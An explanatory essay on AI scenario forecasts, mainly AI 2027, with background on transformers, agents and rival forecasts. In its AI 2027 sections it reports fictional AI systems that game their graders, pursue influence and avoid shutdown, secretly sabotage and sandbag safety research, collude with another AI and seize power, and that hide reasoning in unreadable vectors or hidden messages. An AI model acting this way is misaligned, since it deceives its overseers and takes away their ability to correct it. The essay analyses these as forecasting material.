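# Scenario Forecasts of AI Development and Whether Language Models Can Become General Agents

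## Scenario forecasts, language model agents and what general agency means

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research within a year or two, while others expect progress to level off or to take decades to reach the economy. Part of the disagreement is technical and concerns whether large language models (LLMs), neural networks that companies train to predict text and then to carry out tasks, can do long and unfamiliar work on their own. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that at some point in 2027 a company would probably do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers working without AI. Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete.

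Much of this debate takes place through scenario forecasts, which are concrete, dated stories of how events could unfold. Forecasters make them specific so that anyone can check them against what happens. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), which describes a fictional company whose AI systems automate AI research during 2027.

### Scenarios and probability forecasts

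A probability forecast estimates how likely an outcome is, such as a 30% chance that some milestone arrives by the end of 2028, and leaves everything else about the world open. Anyone can score a long run of such forecasts by checking whether the events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. A scenario instead describes a single course of events, including the actors, causes and dates.

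Some scenarios are meant as predictions, while others are meant for testing plans. *AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal, though it calls its story "one of many possible futures". The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a British planning document, sets out five futures, from a slowdown to a take-off, so that civil servants can test policies against each. It leaves the likelihood of each future out of scope and deliberately assumes no intervention by the UK government, so a missed date would not be an error in this kind of document, as it would be in *AI 2027*.

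Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true, even when its writers aim for accuracy. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that vague statements are more likely to be true but give other people less to argue with. Lifland and his co-authors wrote roughly what they thought most likely on the largest questions: the timing, the role of governments, and whether the AI systems end up with goals their developers did not intend. They then had to fill in details that they thought unlikely. For the AI systems' exact goals, they picked a possibility that, as Lifland recalled, they considered perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

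Each such detail lowers the probability of the whole story. If a story has ten independent turns, each with an 80% chance, the whole story has a chance of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, even though each turn is likely. Readers tend to make the opposite judgment and find a more detailed story more probable. For example, people often give a higher probability to a California earthquake that causes a flood with a thousand deaths than to a flood with a thousand deaths anywhere in North America, although the second includes the first. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A plausible cause makes the outcome easier to imagine, and people mistake that ease for probability.

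Choosing the most likely event at every step creates a different distortion. Lifland gave the example of a shock with a 3% chance each month. A story made of monthly best guesses never includes the shock, because in any given month it probably won't happen. Yet the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97<sup>24</sup>, about 52%. For this reason, the authors tried to keep their story from being too normal, though Lifland later thought they had probably not gone far enough.

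*AI 2027* has two endings: in one, the race between companies and countries continues, and in the other, the leading company slows down. The authors added the more hopeful ending partly because they feared that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. Some readers got that impression anyway. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists articles in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror that implied the authors had been sure of a milestone in 2027.

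### The most likely year and the median year

The year in the title was the modal year, the one in which the authors thought the milestone was most likely to arrive. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The two are the same in a symmetrical distribution, but forecasts of new technology are seldom symmetrical, because a milestone cannot arrive earlier than today and may arrive very late or never. The invented numbers below illustrate the difference.

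| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 11% | 54% |
| 2030 | 8% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 82% |
| After 2035, or never | 18% | |

The modal year is 2027 and the median falls in the second half of 2029. Someone with these beliefs can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 72% chance that the milestone will not arrive by the end of that year.

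According to *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the start of runaway AI research moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives medians for a narrower milestone, the superhuman coder, which is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The medians were October 2027 for Nikola Jurkovic of the evaluation group METR, December 2028 for Lifland and January 2032 for the forecasting company FutureSearch.

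When the group published new estimates around the turn of 2026, several newspapers compared the old modal year with the new medians and reported the difference as a delay. The same comparison in the table above would show a two-year delay for a forecaster whose views had not changed. Kokotajlo did change his forecast. His median for artificial general intelligence, which the group takes to mean AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Counting from the old modal year, 2027, made the shift look about a year longer than it was.

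### How a transformer produces text

Most leading systems use a neural network design called the transformer, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Training sets the strength of each connection, which is called its weight.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. In every layer, it computes three more vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. If each word in "Pleased to meet", an example from *AI 2027*, is one token, the network multiplies the query of "meet" with the keys of all three tokens to get three scores. It then raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 0 and 1 become weights of 0.67, 0.09 and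 0.24. The network sums the three values in those proportions and uses the result to update the vector for "meet". This operation, called attention, lets "Pleased" affect what follows "meet". A real layer runs many such computations in parallel, then transforms each token's vector separately and passes the results to the next layer.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector for the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A small program picks one token, here most likely "you", and adds it to the text. The network then takes the longer text as input, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

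Attention only runs backwards, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. The computer keeps them in memory to avoid recomputing them for each new token. For a new token, it computes one new query, key and value in each layer and compares the query with the stored keys. The weights do not change, so only the text and the stored keys and values carry information from one step to the next. If an operator clears the text and the stored keys and values after an hour of work, the model keeps nothing from that hour. Each token also passes through the same number of layers however hard the question is, and some critics of the design base their case on this limit.

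### From predicting text to acting

Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge. A computer runs the network over an enormous body of text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of 50% incurs a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 90% incurs 0.11. Developers then train the model further on examples of following instructions.

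In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more probable. A program can grade code by running tests on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, the method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction. Long tasks are also hard to practise. AI Futures Project pointed out that a billion attempts at a ten-hour video game would take ten billion hours, and that no company can have a model practise founding a business a billion times a day.

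A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The model's output becomes part of its input, so every later step can use the partial results already written, and a longer chain means more passes through the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits these steps with large gains in mathematics, coding and science. It also found that, since January 2025, improvement had come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more data.

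An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. An ordinary program, called a scaffold, supplies the tools and manages the loop. Suppose the task is to fix a piece of software. The scaffold gives the model the task and a list of commands it can use. The model writes a command to run the tests, the scaffold executes it and appends the error message to the text, and the model then writes a change to the code and another command to test it. The loop ends when the model declares the work finished or reaches a limit on time or text. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs it saves a plan or a list of failed attempts to a file and loads it again later, or the scaffold replaces old material with a summary.

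Forecasters often track agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human would take to do the task. The time horizon measures how hard a task is, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses, and does not directly measure how long an agent can run unattended.

### What general agency means

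General agency is the ability to pursue goals over long periods in unfamiliar settings without human steering. It has several parts, and an agent may have only some of them.

A long task is one whose later steps depend on earlier ones, not just one that involves a lot of work. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them. Debugging a complex system is a long task when each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Unfamiliar settings are a separate difficulty. The fictional Agent-1 in *AI 2027* solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly but still fails at video games it has not played before.

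In his interview with AXRP, Lifland described self-correction as a central part of what he called long-horizon agency. By this he meant noticing mistakes and reliably fixing them, judging whether the work is making progress, and changing approach when it isn't. In 2025, AI Futures Project illustrated the lack of this ability with the model Claude playing Pokémon. Claude spent hours in levels that a person finishes in minutes, repeated things it had already done, and got stuck in loops.

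The remaining parts are learning along the way and choosing subgoals. The same group gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg building Facebook over twenty years. Nobody gave Zuckerberg the list of stages (program the site, raise money, hire people), and he had to learn the skills for several of them by doing the work. On this account, memory, organisation and the ability to learn new skills let people treat a huge project as a series of smaller ones, without any special skill for twenty-year planning.

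Benchmarks cover these parts unevenly. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. An agent that does well on the longer ones has shown persistence and some self-correction. But the task's designers chose the goal, and the agent needed none of the background knowledge that an employee builds up over months in a job. A rising time horizon is therefore better evidence that agents can handle longer tasks than that they can learn or choose goals.

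*Critique of Agent Model* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It analyses agency along five dimensions (goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning) and argues that in a genuine agent all of these must arise inside the system, whereas today's products get much of their competence from the scaffold. This distinction may matter for deciding what counts as an agent, but it matters less for forecasting what AI will do. People also rely on calendars, notebooks and colleagues, and a model that needs notes to finish a year-long project still finishes it. The objection matters in practice if scaffolds fail in settings their engineers did not foresee, which experiments can test.

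### Three claims about architecture

Disputes over whether language models can become general agents often treat three separate claims as one. One is that developers need only scale up the present design with more computing power, data and practice. Kokotajlo's view in 2024, as Lifland described it, came close to this. Kokotajlo thought that AI systems already seemed very good at everything except long-horizon agency, that companies had not yet scaled up training for that skill very much, and that a few more orders of magnitude of such training (three would be a thousandfold increase) might be enough.

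Another claim is that the present design is enough for general agency with additions such as long-term memory or continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after the model is deployed. *AI 2027* is an example of this view, since its later systems have long-term memory and "neuralese", reasoning that passes from step to step as vectors of numbers instead of written text.

The strongest claim is that general agency requires a new architecture. *Critique of Agent Model* proposes one in which an agent would break its goals into subgoals, simulate the results of its actions with a separately trained model of the world, and direct its own learning from real and simulated experience.

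A result can count against one of these claims but not the others. If a model fails at a month-long project on its own but succeeds once engineers give it a better memory, that suggests models need additions as well as scaling. However, the line between an addition and a new architecture is vague. Neuralese, for example, changes what the network feeds back into itself at every step, so a critic who had asked for a new architecture could reasonably count it as one.

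None of the three claims implies a particular date for general agency. A researcher may think that general agency needs a new architecture and still expect it soon, because AI systems that are good at coding and experiments could help find one. In *AI 2027*, the fictional Agent-4 does roughly this when it designs a successor that is arguably a new paradigm.

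## April 2025: AI 2027 and what it assumes about AI architectures

*AI 2027* continues a story that Daniel Kokotajlo began in *What 2026 looks like*, a blog post he published in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued this way to 2026.

In that story, companies spend 2022 turning large models into chatbots that are fun to talk to but erratic. Excitement peaks in 2023. In 2024 companies refine the models they have instead of training much bigger ones, and the models write notes to themselves between steps but easily get distracted and drift into gibberish. By 2025 developers have learned to join many model calls into one system and train it as a whole with reinforcement learning, which produces expert play at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Useful AI assistants follow in 2026. Kokotajlo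 compared a single pass through the network to a snap judgment, so in *What 2026 looks like* the ability to act over many steps had to come from linking passes together, an idea *AI 2027* also relies on.

Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. On Spicer's yearly figures, 19 were fully right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. One of the best predictions was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). Two of the worst were that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. Spicer's impression was that the technical predictions were more accurate than the social ones and that Kokotajlo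 had underestimated the models. Astral Codex Ten lists other misses: AI matched people at Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted surge in AI propaganda did not happen.

This record is good evidence that Kokotajlo could extrapolate AI progress a few years ahead, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI speeds up AI research, because the published story stops before then. Kokotajlo explained in a later comment that his median at the time was around 2029 and that AI took over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about, so he published the earlier years first and never finished the rest.

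In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the book-length *Situational Awareness*. Its opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner based this on extending existing trends. Computing power for training was growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. He also counted gains from changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent, which he called unhobbling. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that the assumptions behind the date needed more scrutiny.

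*AI 2027* also extrapolates trends in a straight line for 2025 and 2026. From 2027 on, however, progress in its scenario rises above those trends because AI systems do research themselves.

### 2025 and 2026: unreliable agents and faster research

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. The story drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

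In mid 2025, companies in the story advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a budget spreadsheet, but few people use them. Specialised coding and research agents do better. They take instructions through workplace chat programs and sometimes save days of work, but they also bungle tasks, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. *AI 2027* attaches test scores and spending figures to many of these claims so that readers can check them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) later estimated that real progress on such measures was roughly 65% as fast as in the story.

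The leading company is the fictional OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. By late 2025 it has trained a public model, Agent-0, with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, 50 times the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4. Its next model, Agent-1, takes 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The company's new data centres could complete a training run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 150 days. *AI 2027* calls this a thousand times GPT-4's training compute, but by its own figures it is 500 times.

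OpenBrain puts most of its effort into AI that helps with AI research. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. AI 2027 calls this an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time that experiments take to run, so it is much lower than the speed-up on any single task. In a hypothetical project where researchers spend 60% of their time writing code and 40% waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, an AI that wrote all the code instantly would cut the project to 40% of its original length, a multiplier of only 2.5.

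The multiplier also leaves out growth in computing power. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, and in its story AI does not speed up the growth of compute during most of 2027. A multiplier of 10 therefore raises the overall pace to 5.5 times normal (the average of 10 and 1), which AI 2027 rounds to 5.

Progress can level off even when the multiplier is high. Suppose human researchers halve the cost of training a model of GPT-4's quality once a year, and a multiplier of 100 suddenly arrives. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers ran into physical limits and diminishing returns. Progress would level off after a few weeks, at the point people would have reached in five to ten years without the AI systems.

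| Date in the story | System | Training compute (FLOP) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-0 | 10<sup>27</sup> | |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.5 |
| By January 2027 | Latest Agent-1 | | 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | | 10 |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's AI systems | | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 50 |

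Later in 2026, OpenBrain sells a version of Agent-1 at a tenth of the original's price. The stock market rises 30% over the year, and junior programmers struggle to find work. China, which has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, begins to merge its companies' research into one national effort around a fictional firm called DeepCent.

### January 2027: training that never finishes

AI 2027 assumes that AI-assisted research will find what the models of 2025 still need in order to automate all research. In the scenario, the first changes are to how Agent-2 learns.

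OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day instead of fixing them once training ends. Copies of the current version attempt a growing collection of video games, coding problems and research tasks. They also produce synthetic training data, which OpenBrain evaluates and filters. OpenBrain trains the model on this material overnight, and the next day's version generates data for the one after it. By March, three huge data centres full of Agent-2 copies produce data, and two more update the weights. OpenBrain also pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. AI 2027 estimates that these recordings cost about $4 billion a year, based on 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour.

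AI 2027 describes Agent-2's daily updates as effectively "online learning". An employee can learn on the job from one awkward meeting, whereas Agent-2 improves because a central training process collects and grades a vast number of attempts. Daily updates make the model more current but don't necessarily make it better at learning from a few examples. In the story, OpenBrain makes most of its progress on that problem later, with Agent-4. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of the scenario's authors responded to a reading that had continual learning arriving by the end of 2025, stressing that it arrives in early 2027 in the story.

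Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, the design and execution of experiments. It is much weaker at what AI 2027 calls research taste, the judgment of what to study and which experiments to run. On that skill it matches an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Even so, it triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and every researcher at the company in effect becomes the manager of a team of AI systems.

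The scenario depends most on today's design at this point. Up to January 2027, it has added more compute, more reinforcement learning and daily updates, but no new way for the network to reason. For the later breakthroughs to arrive on schedule, a language model that still thinks in written text must first become a near-expert research engineer. A critic who believes that such a model would stall at the level of Agent-1 will reject the scenario here, regardless of what neuralese might achieve later. The later steps are harder to dispute for a critic who accepts Agent-2, since thousands of its copies could search for a new architecture.

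In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights. OpenBrain's leaders and the US government now believe that they could lose their lead if they pause at all, and this belief shapes most of their later decisions.

### March 2027: neuralese and learning from expensive answers

Thousands of Agent-2 copies help OpenBrain make major algorithmic advances. AI 2027 describes two in detail: neuralese recurrence and memory, and iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain builds both into Agent-3.

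Neuralese lets a transformer pass more information from its last layer back to its first. In a standard transformer, attention carries information forward through the text and upward through the layers, but only the chosen token carries anything from the last layer back to the first. Any line of reasoning that needs more sequential steps than the network has layers must therefore go through written text. AI 2027 compares this to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing thoughts down.

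A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys log<sub>2</sub>(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, roughly the size of one number in the 16-bit format common in training. The vectors inside the network contain thousands of such numbers. A vector of 4,000 would hold 64,000 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much as the token. A neuralese model sends this vector straight back to its early layers, so it can continue its reasoning without first reducing it to a token. AI 2027 says only that this could transmit more than 1,000 times as much information.

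These figures measure capacity, and the practical gain could be much smaller. A trained network might use only a fraction of the 64,000 bits. A model that reasons in text can also write a thousand tokens when one is too few, and use everything it has written.

Neuralese also makes training slower. When a network trains on the sentence "This is an example", the computer already has all the words, so it can compute the predictions for every position at once. With neuralese, the input for "is" includes a vector that the network produces only after processing "This". The computer must therefore process the sentence one token at a time, which leaves much of an AI chip idle. Hao and colleagues at Meta had published a working version of neuralese in 2024, but as far as AI 2027's authors knew in April 2025, no leading company used it in its best models. AI 2027 tentatively attributes this to the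 slower training.

AI 2027 expected the balance to shift in favor of neuralese by April 2027, because researchers would find better techniques and a larger share of training would take place after pretraining. The second reason is plausible because in reinforcement learning a model has to write its attempts one token at a time anyway, so neuralese has less of a disadvantage there. But AI 2027 gave no measurement of how large the benefit would be, and the date depends on a judgment about tradeoffs that nobody outside the companies could easily check.

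Agent-3 also stores long-term memory as bundles of vectors, while earlier agents keep text notes. Some of these memory banks last for a single task, and others serve every agent working for the same person or company, or in the same type of job. The shared banks would let one copy's experience help the others without a change to the weights.

People cannot read either kind of vector, which is a serious drawback. Researchers can follow a written chain of thought, at least roughly, but with Agent-3 they must ask the model to summarise its own reasoning or examine the vectors with limited tools. Much of the later plot depends on researchers being unable to read the model's reasoning directly.

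Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a way to train models to do quickly what previously took much more time and compute. In the amplification step, the company takes a model, M<sub>0</sub>, and uses far more compute than usual on each problem by letting the model think longer, use tools or consult other copies. It keeps only the best results. In the distillation step, the company trains a new model, M<sub>1</sub>, to reach the same results directly. It then amplifies M<sub>1</sub> and repeats the cycle.

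Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 20% of its attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts and a reliable test identifies any correct answer, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. Training on those successes might raise the success rate of a single attempt to 40%. The company can then move on to problems that the first model couldn't solve even with ten attempts. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, improved in a similar way. It searched through many possible moves to find better ones than its neural network first suggested, then trained the network to suggest those moves.

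The arithmetic depends on how accurately the test judges the model's work. Programs can check mathematics and code, and early versions of IDA had worked in such areas for years. *AI 2027* adds the assumption that by 2027 models can also judge less clear-cut things, such as the quality of a finished piece of work. If they judge badly, each cycle trains the next model to produce whatever impresses the judge. *AI 2027* includes this failure in its plot: Agent-3 learns to be honest where its training can check its claims and to look good elsewhere.

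### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

Agent-3 is the story's superhuman coder, a milestone that *AI 2027* dates partly by extending the growth of AI time horizons. OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed. Each coding agent uses about four copies, so the workforce equals 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up thirtyfold. The progress multiplier rises only from 3 to 4, however, because experiments still need compute, each extra coder adds less, and research taste has proved hard to train with slow feedback and scarce data. *AI 2027* calls the figure of 4 an "uncertain best guess".

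OpenBrain then trains Agent-3 on research itself. A thousand copies get a few hundred chips and a set of open research problems, and they earn higher scores for more impressive progress. By June the multiplier has reached 10. Human researchers no longer write code, but they still contribute judgment, and research would slow by half without them. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini.

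Agent-4 follows in September, although AI 2027's table of milestones dates the superhuman AI researcher to August. Its main advance is in learning efficiency. AI 2027 estimates that a human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 10<sup>24</sup> over the roughly 10<sup>9</sup> seconds a 30-year-old has lived. Agent-4 needs about 4,000 times as much compute as a person to learn the same skills, or 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. OpenBrain uses ten times that amount to give it the equivalent of ten human lifetimes of knowledge. By then the company has the equivalent of 100 million H100s, the standard AI chip of 2024, and the run takes about three weeks.

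The comparison with the brain is rough because it treats a biological estimate and a count of chip operations as the same unit, but it shows how much AI 2027 relies on algorithmic progress. Agent-4's training run is only about 40 times larger than Agent-0's, so most of the difference between a 2025 chatbot and a researcher better than any human has to come from better methods.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed. Each copy is better at AI research than any person, but together they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times because experiments need compute. At that rate, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

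Agent-4's training rewarded success at hard tasks much more than honesty, and in the story Agent-4 also develops its own goals of continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. It secretly sabotages safety research that might expose it. OpenBrain's researchers grow suspicious when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and performance on some safety tasks improves, which suggests that it had been doing them badly on purpose. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and a joint committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

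### The race and slowdown endings

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 works out how its own network functions and uses this to design Agent-5, much of which is readable, though very long, program code instead of trained weights. Agent-5's single goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. It appears in November 2027 and by the end of the year advises most senior US government officials. Over the next two years it directs a vast robot-building programme. In 2029 it and its Chinese counterpart agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1. Officials believe Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it actually serves the two AI systems. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

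In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to message one another in English. Researchers question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. They then build Safer-1 from Agent-2's pretraining, without the neuralese. Safer-1 still has bad goals, but people can read its reasoning, so it cannot plot for long without someone noticing.

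This slows OpenBrain down. Agent-4's multiplier had reached 70 by then, and Safer-1's is about 20. The company uses the readable reasoning to see which training methods produce the goals it intended, and by January 2028 it has Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. The company then returns to a more powerful design with Safer-3, whose architecture resembles Agent-4's. Safer-2 can read Safer-3's reasoning, but people can't. In this ending, English reasoning is a temporary stage that lets the company build a trustworthy overseer before it goes back to neuralese or something like it.

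In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending, and a small committee of executives and officials controls it.

### What the authors forecast and what they made up

*AI 2027* is most confident about the period up to the end of 2026, where trends in compute, algorithms and test scores guided its forecasts. After that, each estimate depends on how much the previous AI system speeds up work on the next one, so errors compound. In the story, progress from a capable research engineer to a system better than all humans at everything takes about a year. *AI 2027* considers it plausible that this could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives a median of about one year from superhuman coder to superintelligence, with wide error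 margins, while the same progress takes nine months in the race ending.

The climb is therefore about as fast as the authors expected, but it starts earlier than most of them expected. Their median forecasts for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one in five chance that AI develops at least that fast.

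Of its architectural assumptions, AI 2027 most clearly presents neuralese as a forecast, giving a date, a reason and some alternatives. Models might learn to think in artificial languages that are efficient but hard for people to read. Or companies might train written reasoning to look good, which would teach models to hide messages in harmless-looking text. Either alternative would fit the plot as well as neuralese, because the later chapters depend on people no longer being able to tell what the AI is thinking. AI 2027 also says that the first systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English, which would make the story "importantly different and more optimistic".

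Daily training is a forecast too, though AI 2027 gives less argument for its timing. IDA extends a method that already worked on problems with checkable answers, but it is uncertain how soon AI judges will be reliable enough for everything else. The exact month of the breakthroughs is better read as a detail the story needed. The authors expected faster research to find something that worked, and they had to name it to describe Agent-3. If a different discovery had the same effect in the same year, the forecast would still be right in substance. This also makes the forecast hard to refute by showing that any one technique fails. The early multipliers are a better test, because Agent-1 has to raise the pace of research to 1.5 and then 2 times normal before OpenBrain discovers anything new about architecture, and those figures belong to the part of the story that the authors considered best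 grounded.

Other details are plot devices, as the authors mostly acknowledged. They invented a single leading company to avoid singling out a real one, and picked a particular type of government contract only because the story needed one. They were unsure what an AI like Agent-4 would want, and thought it quite plausible that it would care about people to some extent. They also thought its scheming might well go unnoticed, in which case the October vote would never happen.

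From that vote onwards, AI 2027 describes the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, a task the authors compared to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They wrote the race ending by following what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same vote and looked for the most likely route to a future in which humans stay in control. They found this ending harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad position.

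## 2025: rival scenarios of a plateau or of slow adoption

The main rival forecasts of 2025 departed from the events in *AI 2027* at different points. In March, weeks before *AI 2027* came out, Thane Ruthenis argued in *A Bear Case* (2025) that language models would remain useful tools and never become general agents. In April, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even much more capable AI would take decades to transform the economy.

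| Scenario | Key date | Assumption about architecture | Assumption about adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI takes over AI research during 2027 | Today's design is enough to start with, and AI-assisted research finds the rest | AI companies and governments use each new system almost at once |
| *A Bear Case* | A breakthrough, probably in the 2030s | Language models cannot become general agents | Wide use as tools by the 2030s |
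| *AI as Normal Technology* | Transformative effects over decades | None, since the argument covers any kind of AI | Slow, because of reliability, habits, organisations and laws |

### A Bear Case: useful tools, then a breakthrough

Ruthenis expected language models to keep improving, but in ways that mattered less and less for general intelligence. GPT-4.5, which had just come out, seemed to him only subtly better than GPT-4, and he thought GPT-5 would be a smaller step still. He expected even models trained with 1,000 or 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, which companies might build by 2029, to bring only small conveniences and higher test scores. He thought reinforcement learning would produce tools that worked reliably on fixed kinds of task, mostly ones where a program can check the answer, but failed on others.

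Ruthenis based this forecast on his view that a language model's abilities are more scattered than a person's. A person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, but he thought a model could solve only the problems whose solutions appear in its training data, plus their close neighbours. He argued that models look more general than this because nobody has a good idea of what the training data contains.

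Ruthenis also thought that users do part of the work without noticing. Someone who asks a model for 16 research ideas and pursues the one good one supplies only four bits of information (log<sub>2</sub> 16), so the choice is easy to overlook, even though it may be the hard part. He believed that models left to themselves picked the good idea no more often than chance.

He defines agency as staying on target after a task becomes too complicated to match any pattern the model has memorised. The evidence in early 2025 seemed to support him. Coding agents broke down once a program grew complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. He discounted METR's results because its tasks had unusually clean conditions, where the correct solution was often the easiest thing to try.

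In this forecast, language models are used throughout the economy by the 2030s and have eliminated some narrow jobs, but people still direct them. Companies that replace their staff wholesale lose out to companies that don't. Ruthenis declined to predict when or whether investment in language models would collapse, because the AI companies had plenty of money and real products. At some unknown point, someone finds a different approach, which could be a slight change to the present architecture or something entirely new. Ruthenis wrote that everyone would then die within a year "by default".

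Ruthenis roughly guessed that the missing ideas would take 5 to 15 years, which puts the breakthrough between 2030 and 2040. This is closer to *AI 2027* than the word "bear" suggests. The *AI 2027* team's median AGI forecasts ran from 2028 to 2035, so the two ranges overlap from 2030 to 2035. Ruthenis disagreed with the team mainly about how AGI would be reached.

He gave this picture about an 80% chance, and left the other 20% for the possibility that someone could assemble language models into a system that improves itself. He made an exception for mathematics. If AI "solved" it, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might fail. By his own reasoning, then, the rest of the forecast becomes less certain if AI settles famous open problems.

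The last step, from breakthrough to catastrophe in a year, drew the most detailed technical objection in the comments. If AI made no important progress for eight years and then became catastrophic in one, progress would have to speed up about eightfold. One commenter estimated that the transformer changed the rate of improvement in language modelling by less than a factor of two. The commenter thought it more likely that a new design would take about two years to overtake transformers, after which AI would improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before.

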